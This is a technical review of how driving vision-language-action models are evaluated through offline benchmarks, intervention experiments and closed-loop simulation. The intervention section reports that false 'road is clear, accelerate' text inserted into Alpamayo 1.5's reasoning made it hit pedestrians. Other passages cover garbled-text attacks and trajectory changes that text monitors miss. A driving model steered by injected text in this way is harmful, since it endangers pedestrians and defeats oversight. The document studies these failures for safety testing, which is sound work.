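In NAVSIM's first version, the model plans only once, from a position that the human driver reached, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. Cao and colleagues addressed this in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the basis for NAVSIM's second version. Before the test, they use the recording to render what the cameras would have seen from nearby positions, with the car a little to one side or pointing in a slightly different direction. The model plans from the original images and then from the rendered ones. The final score gives most weight to the rendered views closest to where the model's first plan would have taken the car.

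The tester can therefore check whether a model that drifts towards the van can correct its course, without running an interactive simulation. The second version also scores more rules, including obedience to traffic lights. However, a tester can only use views prepared in advance, and those far from the recorded route may be poorly rendered.

Waymo's rater feedback score uses human ratings to evaluate a model's planned trajectory. The company introduced it in 2025 with a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, selected for events that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving. Raters score several possible trajectories for a scene from 0 to 10. If the model's plan matches a rated trajectory, it receives that trajectory's score, and the score falls as the plan moves away from the rated ones.

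Raters can give a high score to a car that slows for a parked van even if the recorded driver did not, so their scores avoid NAVSIM's penalty for caution. But an excellent plan may score badly if nobody thought to rate it. The winner of Waymo's 2025 challenge, a VLM called Poutine, scored 7.99 on the test scenes, while the recorded human drives scored 8.13 on a separate validation set. When models come this close to the human score, small further gains are probably weak evidence of improved safety.

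### How well offline scores predict closed-loop driving

Cao and colleagues compared offline scores with results from closed-loop simulation for a range of planners. Pseudo-simulation scores accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores between planners (*R*² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method (*R*² = 0.7).

This correlation still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single planner. If closed-loop scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across all planners, knowing a planner's offline score reduces the uncertainty to 10 × √0.2, or about 4.5 points. The offline test can separate a poor planner from a good one, but it can't show which of two models is better when they are less than half a point apart. For example, it can't rank NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models, whose offline errors differed by half a centimetre. The closed-loop scores also come from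 a simulator, which has its own errors, and the correlation is for average scores rather than rare crashes.

Offline tests are most useful for finding faults early. After retraining a model, engineers can rerun the same 10,000 scenes within hours and look at each one in which the plan got worse. If a model misses a clearly visible pedestrian, or gives the same answer when the image is black, engineers can tell it has a defect without using a simulator. Offline tests also make it easier to search for triggering conditions, such as a dark coat against a dark van, to use in closed-loop tests. A good offline score mainly shows that a model is worth testing in closed loop.

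## Intervention experiments: do stated reasons and visible hazards control the driving?

A driving model might write "slow down because someone could step out from behind the van" and then slow down. This reason is plausible because it fits the scene and the action. It is faithful only if it reflects what made the car slow down. If the car slowed because the vehicle in front did, and would have done the same without the van, the reason is plausible but unfaithful. Grading the text and the trajectory separately can't distinguish a faithful reason from one that is only plausible, so researchers run intervention experiments, in which they change one thing and measure the effect on the trajectory.

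### How to change only one thing

In the van scene, a tester could keep the images unchanged and replace the model's reason with "the road is clear, so keep your speed". If the planned trajectory stays the same, the text wasn't controlling it. The tester could also erase the van from the images and let the model write a new reason. If the car still slows down, the van wasn't necessary for the slowdown.

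These experiments can give misleading results without controls. Alpamayo's output varies from run to run, so testers need to use the same random seed before and after the change.

Inserting text might also disturb the model by itself. To check this, the tester removes the model's own reason and reinserts it using the same procedure, which should change nothing. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study Uber published in June, ran this check on three models. Alpamayo's internal values and planned trajectories did not change, and the planned trajectories of another model, ORION, changed by less than 2 millimetres.

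A network may also react to a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, a study from the Korean university KAIST, subtract this reaction:

effect of meaning = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

Here *D* is the average distance between the trajectories that follow from two texts. If an edit moves the trajectory by 0.8 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.5 m, only 0.3 m counts as an effect of meaning. But *D* doesn't measure direction, so a large effect could mean that the car braked when the text told it to, or that it sped up instead.

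### ORION: reasons that match the driving without steering it

Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They first measured how often the speed change described in a model's text matched its planned speed. ORION had the highest agreement, at 74% to 100% across all scenarios and distances. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian, and to 13% at 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car blocking its lane. Some of this mismatch is harmless, because Alpamayo often braked early and its text still called for slowing down when the car was already moving very slowly.

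The researchers then took a text that had made ORION brake and substituted it for ORION's own text at every step of a drive along an empty street. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.437 m on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense shortened it by practically the same amount, 0.429 m, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m.

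Meaningful warnings made ORION drive faster. With a text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, it averaged 8.17 m/s on the street, compared with 6.45 m/s with its own text. The text that made it brake recommended keeping speed.

ORION's text therefore influences its driving, but not through the meaning of the words. Its stated reasons and actions agree because both depend on the same images. A tester who measured only the agreement, or only the 0.437 m, could easily have concluded that the stated reasons control the driving.

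### Alpamayo 1.5: reasons strong enough to cause a crash

Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the inserted text. The table shows how each text changed the distance the model planned to travel in the next two seconds and the distance it travelled in closed-loop driving, both on the same empty street.

| Inserted text | Planned distance over 2 s | Distance driven after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reason | 0.000 m | −0.6 m |
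| "Accelerate", the road is clear | +0.083 m | +0.2 m |
| "Stop", a pedestrian blocks the lane | −0.346 m | −14.9 m |
| "Stop", a stationary car blocks the lane | −0.391 m | −20.1 m |

The braking effects accumulated as the car drove. The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 17.1 to 23.0 m. In closed loop, neither the model's own reason nor the text about accelerating had an effect distinguishable from zero.

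Next, Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the road and inserted text stating that the road was clear, with an instruction to accelerate. Without this text, Alpamayo 1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car, the text had no effect. The researchers conclude that text can override the images when the obstacle is visually weak, but not when it fills the view.

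This explanation is reasonable, although there were only four trials per condition and the obstacles differed in kind as well as size. It is a concern for the van scene, where at first only the pedestrian's shoulder may be visible at the edge of a van.

Tests in CARLA probably exaggerate the danger. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so simulated graphics may weaken its vision and let the text influence its driving more. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes measured in CARLA as upper bounds. On a second simulated road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts while writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With the inserted text about accelerating, it finished the route every time.

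The same braking texts barely affected Alpamayo-R1, shortening its planned distance by 0.043 m for the pedestrian and 0.066 m for the car. The public version of R1 didn't receive the reinforcement learning that rewards agreement between reasons and actions, while version 1.5 did. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to this training. But they note that version 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and was trained on more data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

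### Editing reasons on real images

Manalu and colleagues repeated the test on real recordings from 349 driving events in NVIDIA's dataset and 799 scenes in DriveLM. They added AutoVLA, a research model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning before its actions. To compare models, they blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's trajectory moved (3.28 m on average for Alpamayo 1.5). The table gives the effect of each text edit as a share of that distance, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. ORION's figures come from DriveLM and the others from NVIDIA's data.

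| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 17.1% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| ORION | 7.4% | 8.0% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8% | 0.8% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% |

AutoVLA and ORION depend mostly on having some ordinary text present, and less on its content. This agrees with Uber's result for ORION, even though Uber used simulated images and KAIST used real ones. By contrast, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason has little effect, but changing the decision in that reason moves the trajectory, whichever way the researchers change it.

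The choice of edit can therefore decide the conclusion. A tester who only deleted Alpamayo 1.5's text would report that the model ignores it.

Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasons and actions weak, partly because the largest effect of changing a reason's meaning on Alpamayo 1.5 is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. This is a harsh standard, because a car without cameras can't see the road, the lane or any obstacle, while a car that acts on a changed reason should still follow the road and avoid collisions. Rewriting the decisions moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's planned path 2.1 m more than paraphrasing them did, which could be enough to hit someone.

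The left-right results are more worrying. When AutoVLA's unedited text described a move to the left or right on DriveLM, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases. The same was true in only 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is roughly chance. Some of these mismatches may be due to the measure, which uses only the path's endpoint. On a road that bends to the right, a car can nudge left around a van and still end up to the right of where it started.

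### Why CausalDriveBench found no effect

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict both studies. In a real scene where the car accelerates through a green light, the researchers inserted five different reasons into Alpamayo 1.5, calling for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The planned paths stayed close together, even when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's past motion from the model. The paper concludes that the reasons have no measurable influence on Alpamayo 1.5.

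Neither the use of real images nor the emptiness of the scene can explain this result, because KAIST found an effect with real images too, and Uber measured its large effects on an empty street.

The strength of the visual signal can't explain the lack of effect either. If the images had overridden the text, hiding them should have let the text control the trajectory. But the inserted reason still had no effect when the images and the motion history were both hidden, which left it as almost the only information. The inserted text may therefore never have reached the part of the model that plans the trajectory. Putting the model's own reason back wouldn't reveal this fault, because the trajectory would stay the same whether or not the text got through. A finding of no effect needs a positive control, an edit already known to change the trajectory, and the paper doesn't describe one for Alpamayo.

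The type of edit explains part of the disagreement. Chembu and colleagues also removed the reason and saw no deviation, which fits KAIST's figure of 0.2% for deleted text. But their five inserted reasons resemble KAIST's rewritten decisions, which had the largest effect.

How they measured the effect may explain more. The finding comes from a single scene, and the paper plots the curves without giving distances. Uber's strongest text shortened the planned distance over two seconds by 0.39 m. On a straight road, that would make the plotted curve only slightly shorter, which is easy to miss. The absence of left and right turns would be easier to notice, but KAIST also found that the direction stated in Alpamayo 1.5's text is a poor predictor of its path. If the text affects speed much more than steering, the three studies are fairly consistent, though none of them tested this directly.

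CausalDriveBench also contains evidence against its own conclusion. In 1,000 further tests, the researchers changed a premise in the prompt, for example by stating that the light was red, and asked for a new trajectory. According to the paper, such a premise enters the model through the same channel as its reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 34% of these tests and clearly changed in the right direction in 16.8%. Random variation may account for some of the changes, but the model does not appear to ignore text.

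A probe of one scene shouldn't outweigh KAIST's results from 349 events. On present evidence, Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons affect its driving moderately on real images and strongly in an unfamiliar simulator.

### Changing what the cameras see

Faithfulness also requires the reason to depend on the scene. Manalu and colleagues tested this on AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models by using an image editor to erase 425 objects that the models had named in their reasons, along with the objects' shadows and reflections. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new trajectories didn't always follow the new reasons. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left, but its trajectory stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this kind of mismatch occurred.

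Erasing an object tests whether a model stops mentioning it, while adding one tests whether the model notices a new danger, which is closer to the problem at the van. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) painted hazards into real images. Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasons and trajectories each responded appropriately in roughly one case in six. The model both recognised the hazard and correctly gave it as the reason for its action in only 4.6% of cases.

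If the two kinds of response were independent, they would coincide in about 2.6% of cases, so there may be some link between them. But some hazards are easier to see than others, which would produce a link even if the reason had no influence on the trajectory. Painted hazards can also look unnatural, so the failure rate on real ones may be lower. Even so, a model that stops mentioning a pedestrian in its reasons once the pedestrian is erased may not notice a new one.

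### What 300 outputs from Alpamayo-R1 can show

A model's stated reasons can be wrong about the scene or the action even without any intervention. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 real clips and checked its text against labelled objects and its own trajectory. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, the average of a score for naming the right objects (35.3%) and a score for doing what the text says (49.6%).

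The object score is too strict to serve as a measure of safety. Alpamayo writes one sentence about what matters for its decision, but the score also penalises it for leaving out relevant objects. The researchers count any pedestrian within 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side as relevant. Their 94 "missed pedestrians" are cases where the text didn't mention such a person, which doesn't show that the model failed to see them. Many may have been standing safely on a pavement.

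The mismatches between words and actions are more serious. When the text described a stop, the planned trajectory did not stop in 37.9% of cases. The test counts a stop only if the car is almost stationary by the end of the plan, which covers 6.4 seconds for Alpamayo. A car braking gently from 40 km/h at 1.5 m/s² needs 7.4 seconds, so some of these plans may have been slow stops. But in 50 of the 78 mismatches, the text described braking or stopping and the planned trajectory had the car carry on.

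Mayumu and colleagues suggest that Alpamayo's trajectory format suits steering better than speed control. This is hard to reconcile with the format, which includes an acceleration for every tenth of a second. Their steering results also conflict with KAIST's: they found that R1 always carried out its stated nudges, whereas KAIST found that R1's path matched the stated direction only about half the time. The two teams probably used different criteria for a sideways movement, and that question needs to be settled before anyone relies on either figure.

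The researchers then mildly degraded the front camera images. The trajectory changed in 97.7% of cases, and in 14.3% it changed while the text stayed the same. They call these cases "silent failures" because anyone monitoring the text would miss the change. However, changing only the random seed also changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips. The paper doesn't report how often the seed alone changed the trajectory, so we can't tell how many of the trajectory changes were caused by the degraded images.

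*Lost in Fog* found that sensor disturbances shifted Alpamayo-R1's trajectory 5.3 times as far when its explanation also changed as when it didn't. A changed explanation is therefore a useful warning sign, but this result doesn't show that it caused the larger shift, because a badly damaged image could change both the explanation and the trajectory.

### Do the models follow instructions?

Passengers could also reasonably use text to ask the car to wait behind the van or to pass it. If the car passes when asked to, it may be following the instruction, or it may pass every van whatever the passenger asks.

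*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by starting the same scene twice with opposite instructions, both safe and feasible. The model gets credit for a pair only if it carries out both instructions. In 64 such pairs in CARLA, each with three wordings, Alpamayo 1.5 carried out 8.07% of single instructions and 1.04% of pairs. LMDrive, the best of the six main systems on single instructions, carried out 12.24% of them but completed no pairs.

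Across the six systems, 93.2% of successes had no successful counterpart. Low success rates alone would produce much the same number, since a model that succeeded at random on 8% of instructions would leave about 92% of its successes unpaired. The figure therefore does not prove that the models simply repeat one manoeuvre, and the low success rates are the stronger finding.

A good driving score gives almost no indication of whether a passenger can direct the car. Across 30 pairs of instructions in reconstructed real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had no collisions, never left the road, and scored 97.17 out of 100 for progress along the reference path, but it did not complete any pair. In one scene, it stayed in its lane and drove equally well whether it was told to keep its lane or move to the left lane. The newer Alpamayo 2 Super carried out 13.33% of single instructions, slightly more than version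 1.5, but also completed no pair.

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested how the first Alpamayo model and version 1.5 drive when their text input is garbled, as it might be by imperfect speech recognition. They kept the meaning of the text and the camera images unchanged. In closed loop, the garbled text led to sustained deviations from the recorded route, beyond those of the undisturbed run, in 72% of drives with the first model and 48% with version 1.5. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, which a comparison of two undisturbed drives would reveal.

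Changes in the reasoning and changes in the trajectory were only weakly correlated. Garbled text sometimes altered the stated reason without altering the driving, and sometimes did the reverse. Version 1.5 resisted the disturbances better overall, but when a disturbance did succeed, it more consistently made the planned trajectory more dangerous. A simple rule-based clean-up of the input roughly halved the rate at which disturbances altered the reasoning. The clean-up takes so little effort that omitting it would be hard to justify, though it wouldn't stop disturbances that change the text's meaning or the images.

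Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found that both models largely ignored malicious instructions when the text was clean. This is only partly reassuring, because Alpamayo 1.5 also rarely follows ordinary instructions in Language2Drive.

### What written reasons are worth as safety evidence

Agreement between a model's reasons and its actions shouldn't count for much in a safety argument. ORION had the best agreement in Uber's tests, although the meaning of its text didn't control its driving. NVIDIA's reported 37% gain in agreement from reinforcement learning therefore needs support from experiments that edit the text. Uber's results for Alpamayo 1.5 provide some of that support, but they come from simulated streets.

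A good understanding of cause and effect in a scene also doesn't guarantee good driving, or vice versa. CausalDriveBench has 7,285 questions about which objects affect the car now, which could soon do so and which are irrelevant. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, partly because the benchmark counts unreadable answers as wrong. Yet its trajectories were the fourth most accurate of the 13 models. Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two abilities across the 13 models (*r* = −0.1), though a sample this small can't rule out a moderate one.

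If a model's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they control the driving, a false statement that the road is clear can make the car hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. Engineers have to treat such text as part of the control system and look for conditions that trigger false reasons, as ISO 21448 requires for any functional insufficiency. Errors are less dangerous in text that doesn't control the driving, but an investigator can't rely on that text to explain a crash. Developers may want stated reasons that can make the car more cautious but can never cancel braking for a person the cameras have detected. None of these experiments shows a model with that property.

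Written reasons can still help engineers find faults. If a model writes "stop" but plans to keep going, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. Monitors such as the one in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) check for such conflicts while the car is driving. This check misses the error when a model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear, and plans to keep going, because the two outputs agree.

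Better training data might make reasons more faithful. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, trained a model on reasons taken from the rule-based planner that had chosen each trajectory, so the reasons in the training data were true by construction. With three cameras, this cut the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 m in simulation. The trained model could still learn to produce both the reason and the trajectory from the images, without the reason affecting the trajectory. Lower error doesn't rule this out, so the model needs the same editing tests as the others.

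For the van, useful evidence would come from testing the exact model that will run in the car, using images from the car's own cameras. Testers would erase the van and check that the car no longer slows early, then add part of a pedestrian and check that it brakes. They would also insert a false "road is clear" into the model's written reasoning and check that the car still brakes. Alpamayo 2 Edge may not write a reason while it approaches the van, in which case testers can only change the images.

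## Closed-loop simulation and how far it can be trusted

In closed-loop simulation, testers can let a driving model's mistakes build up and crash the car thousands of times without hurting anyone. But software generates the images, traffic and physics, and if any of these differs too much from real driving conditions, passing the test is little evidence that the model is safe on the road.

### One simulation step

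A simulator repeats a short cycle many times a second. In a setup that NVIDIA describes, a renderer called OmniDreams produces the camera images, an Alpamayo model drives, and a program called AlpaSim keeps track of where everything is. In the van scene, one cycle would go like this:

1. The renderer produces what the car's cameras would see from its current position, including the van and perhaps a shoulder behind it.
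2. The driving model takes these images and plans a trajectory.
3. The simulator works out how far the car gets along that trajectory in the next fraction of a second.
4. The simulator moves everyone else. The pedestrian takes part of a step and, if the simulated traffic is reactive, the driver behind starts to brake.
5. A scoring program checks whether the car has hit anyone, left the road or broken a traffic rule.

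Small errors in any of these steps can change the result. Suppose the real car brakes at 7 m/s² and the simulated one at 8 m/s², both after a delay of 0.19 seconds. From 40 km/h, the simulated car stops in 9.8 metres and the real one in 10.9. If the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, the car passes the simulated test even though it would hit the pedestrian on the road.

### Game engines, reconstructions and world models

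Simulators differ most in how they produce the images. CARLA draws the scene from 3D models of streets, cars and people, as a video game does, so a tester can place the van and the pedestrian exactly and repeat the scene. But the images look artificial, and a model trained on real ones may behave differently. That may be why Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck on a CARLA road in Uber's tests while generating text about speed bumps that weren't there.

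Neural reconstruction trains a network on a recorded drive so that it can render the scene from positions the cameras never occupied. NeuroNCAP, HUGSIM and NVIDIA's NuRec all work this way, and AlpaSim can use NuRec as its renderer. According to Topan and colleagues, a tester can also change the car's approach speed in NuRec or add a vehicle that blocks the view at a critical moment. A real drive past a parked van can therefore become a test with a pedestrian behind the van. The images are realistic near the recorded path but get worse further away, because the recording lacks the parts of the scene that were out of the cameras' view.

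A generative world model can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. OmniDreams, trained on 21,000 hours of driving, generates the next few frames from the most recent frames, a text prompt and a simplified description of the scene from AlpaSim. Waymo's World Model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it through text, driving actions or the layout of the scene, and can convert ordinary dashcam videos into simulations. Waymo's examples include scenes with a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with floating furniture.

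The simulator a tester needs depends on the safety claim. Topan and colleagues point out that replaying recordings is enough to find false emergency braking, because the false alarm is itself the failure. Testing the van scene requires closed-loop simulation with realistic images, because the outcome depends on how early the model recognises the danger and what the car does next.

### CARLA's driving score

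Most CARLA tests report a driving score. For *n* routes, it is

DS = (1/*n*) Σ *RC*ᵢ × Π *p*ᵢⱼ

where *RC*ᵢ is the share of route *i* that the car completes and each *p*ᵢⱼ is a penalty factor for one offence on that route. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 90% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores

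0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.378

or about 38 out of 100. A car that drives faultlessly for 38% of the route and then stops for good gets the same score, although its developers have a completely different problem to fix.

The more dangerous car can even score higher. If the van is 40% of the way along the route, a car that waits behind it forever scores 40, while one that hits the pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50.

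Testers also have to check which version of the evaluation rules a paper used. One version multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly, while the other reports speed separately and allows more time. Hydra-NeXt, an end-to-end model, scores 65.89 under the first and 73.86 under the second.

Wang and colleagues compared eight driving models' scores in CARLA with their scores in NAVSIM, the offline test with recorded traffic. Progress along the route in NAVSIM predicted the CARLA driving score well (a rank correlation of 0.83), while avoiding collisions predicted it much less well (0.45). All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding collisions, and such a narrow range makes a weak correlation likely. One of them, SafeDrive, had the best collision score in NAVSIM but the fifth-best driving score in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow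 driving, but their comparison uses the version of the rules without those penalties. SafeDrive may have got stuck, run out of time or driven worse in CARLA.

The success rate is stricter because it counts only the routes that a car completes in time and without any offence. A route with a collision counts as a failure, however well the car drove otherwise.

### Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is the most widely used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving. Its 220 CARLA routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, which *BLUE* (2026) groups into merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Each route is only about 150 metres long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), so together they total about 33 km.

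The table shows some recent results. The figures for ORION, AutoVLA and AgentWorld come from *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The others come from *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Uses a language model | Driving score | Success rate |
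|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| ORION | Yes | 77.74 | 54.62% |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 78.84 | 57.73% |
| AgentWorld | Yes | 81.17 | 61.36% |
| SimLingo | Yes | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| SparseDriveV2 | No | 89.15 | 70.00% |
| TFv6 | No | 94.70 | 82.1% |

TFv6 fails on 18% of the routes even though its driving score is close to perfect. If its successful runs all score 100, the failed ones average about 70, which is the score a car gets for finishing a route after running a red light.

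The table doesn't show that language models make cars drive worse. TFv6 also has lidar, and it learned from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driving program with access to the simulator's own data. UniAD learned from a less consistent driver, whose speed varied a lot when it repeated the same scene.

*Comfortably Stuck* (2026), the same team's audit of Bench2Drive, reran eight drivers from their published versions. SimLingo's score rose to 87.68 and ORION's fell to 75.33. These shifts are larger than the gap between ORION and AutoVLA, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of those two is better. PDM-Lite scored 96.59 and succeeded on 91.19% of routes. TFv6 is so close that Bench2Drive has little room left to separate the best models.

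#### What the audit found

The audit's most serious finding is that Bench2Drive's default controller, which converts a model's planned path into steering commands, sometimes ignores the path and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios, it did this in more than half of all frames. When the auditors switched this behaviour off on ten of the routes, UniAD no longer succeeded on any of them, and its driving score dropped to 19.76, compared with 53.42 before. The score of VAD, a similar model, barely changed.

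On the same ten routes, a program that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the route scored 48.57. UniAD and VAD scored only four or five points more under the default rules, which is a serious weakness in the benchmark. ORION and SimLingo don't pass their planned paths to this controller, so this fault doesn't affect them.

Bench2Drive's comfort score is also unreliable. Its code confuses degrees with radians and assumes the wrong sampling rate, so almost any movement counts as uncomfortable. Every second a car stands still counts as comfortable. Across the eight drivers, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent stationary. The AgentWorld paper presents its high comfort score as a sign of smooth driving, but that claim needs to be checked with the corrected measure.

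#### Familiar scenarios

Bench2Drive's training drives cover the same 44 kinds of scenario as its test, so a model may do well because it has learned how these particular scenarios unfold. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested this with 200 CARLA routes, which pair ordinary scenes with unusual ones from 17 new classes. The success rate of several leading models fell by 22.8% on average. For example, a model that has seen many simulated pedestrians step out from behind vans might brake for that pattern but miss someone who steps out from behind a skip.

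### Bench2ADVLM

Many driving VLMs only write text, so they can't steer a simulated car. *Bench2ADVLM* adds a second language model that translates their answers into steering, throttle and brake commands for CARLA. The translator either writes the numbers or picks a command from a fixed list. *Bench2ADVLM* tested four older VLMs on the Bench2Drive routes and repeated each test ten times.

All four VLMs did badly. OmniDrive had the highest success rate, 12.99%, and the highest driving score, 43.75, though with different translators. Its success rate fell as low as 5.14% depending on the translator and how it chose commands. Each result therefore applies to a VLM and its translator together, and a crash doesn't show which of the two was at fault. Another VLM, DriveLM, raised its success rate from 9.09% to 12.52% when it could add a speed to its instructions, so some of the failures were evidently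 due to vague instructions rather than a poor understanding of the scene.

The benchmark also has 220 versions of the routes that are more dangerous. The paper reports that driving scores fell by 26.1% on average in these, but the scores in its table imply an average fall of about 14%. A fall of 26% matches one of OmniDrive's results.

### NeuroNCAP

NeuroNCAP tests whether a car can avoid an imminent crash. It uses reconstructed scenes from the nuScenes dataset and puts the car on course to hit something stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. Scores run from 0 to 5. According to *PrismAD* (2026), a car gets full marks for avoiding the collision and partial marks for slowing down before impact. In the van scene, a car that brakes from 40 to 23 km/h before hitting the pedestrian would score higher than one that doesn't brake. This is sensible because a slower impact is less likely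 to kill, but testers also need the collision rate.

*AutoVLA-D* (2026), a November paper on a VLA of that name, gives these results:

| Model | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 89% |
| Impromptu VLA | 2.15 | 66% |
| ImagiDrive-S | 3.49 | 45% |
| AutoVLA-D | 3.63 | 36% |

Even AutoVLA-D crashed in more than a third of all runs and in 44% of runs with an oncoming vehicle. These scenes are much more dangerous than normal traffic, so the figures do not represent crash rates on real roads.

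The paper also illustrates why closed-loop tests are necessary. The researchers trained a second pair of models, one with their new planning step and one without. Both had an average error of 0.30 m offline on nuScenes, but in NeuroNCAP the model with the new step crashed in 39% of runs and the one without it in 68%.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *BEVLM* (2026) reports a score of 2.38 for UniAD, more than three times the score in the table above. When a model beats a UniAD score taken from another paper, the reason may therefore be a difference in setup.

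### A competent human as the pass mark

A benchmark score doesn't show whether a crash was avoidable. If a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead, no driver can stop in time. Testers therefore compare the car with a simulated human driver in the same scene. The car fails if it has a collision that the simulated driver avoids.

Waymo's established reference model, NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict), estimates when an attentive driver would react to a threat. In June 2026, Waymo and Delft University of Technology presented a more complete model, ReD (Reference Driver). ReD simulates how a careful and competent driver updates their beliefs about a scene, deals with uncertainty about what others will do, and chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to minimise surprise.

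For the van, the most important addition is that ReD can also model how a driver avoids getting into a dangerous situation. Suppose a human needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A reference driver who passes the van at 40 km/h travels 11 metres before braking, and so is still going at full speed when they hit a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. A robotaxi that reacts faster and hits the same pedestrian at 23 km/h would beat this reference. But it would fail against a careful driver, who might slow to 20 km/h beside the van and stop in 7.8 metres, before reaching the pedestrian.

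The pass mark therefore depends on how cautious the reference driver is before any danger is visible. Waymo has a stake in that choice because it grades its own cars with ReD. It has released the research code under a non-commercial licence, so academics can check how ReD behaves in scenes like this one. Even a car that always matches ReD could have too many crashes if it gets into dangerous situations more often than people do.

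### Checking a simulator against the road

The most direct check on a simulator is to replay a real drive. Topan and colleagues recommend rerunning the drive in simulation with the same vehicle, software version and sensor inputs, then measuring how far the result diverges from what happened on the road. They track this divergence separately for each safety claim and measure it again as the simulator and the car's software change.

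The acceptable size of the gap depends on the scene, because a small difference in speed can decide whether the car hits someone. Suppose the real car slowed to 30 km/h beside the van and the simulated one to 33 km/h. With the same brakes and delay as before, the real car stops in 6.5 metres and the simulated one in 7.7. If the pedestrian appears 7 metres ahead, only the simulated car hits them. Since a model's output can vary from run to run, the tester should also repeat the simulation to see how much of the gap is random.

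A replay mostly tests the simulator near the recorded path. If the real car drove past a van without incident, the log doesn't show what would have happened if the car had swerved. The close match between real and simulated drives in NVIDIA's Sim2Val study has the same limitation, because it concerned average distances to other vehicles, not crashes.

#### One simulator against another

To test OmniDreams, NVIDIA ran four driving systems through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and another simulator, NuRec. The two simulators ranked the systems in the same order. NVIDIA concludes that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for evaluating driving models.

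This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either simulator ranks the systems in the same order as real-world driving would. The test was also fairly easy, because three of the four systems were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two and one cameras, and most simulators should be able to show that the same model drives worse with one camera than with four.

The behaviour of simulated traffic can matter as much as the images. In another NVIDIA test, on 574 reconstructed scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision rate of 6.9%, compared with 4.2% for a driving model built from OmniDreams. Most of the difference came from rear collisions, which had rates of 5.3% and 3.0%. Some of these may have happened because the car braked for no reason, and others because the simulated driver behind didn't react as a person would. Without rear collisions, the rates are 1.6% and 1.3%, or roughly nine scenes against seven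 if each scene ran once. A tester would need to know how realistic the simulated drivers behind the car were before concluding that one model is safer.

#### Simulated and real driving

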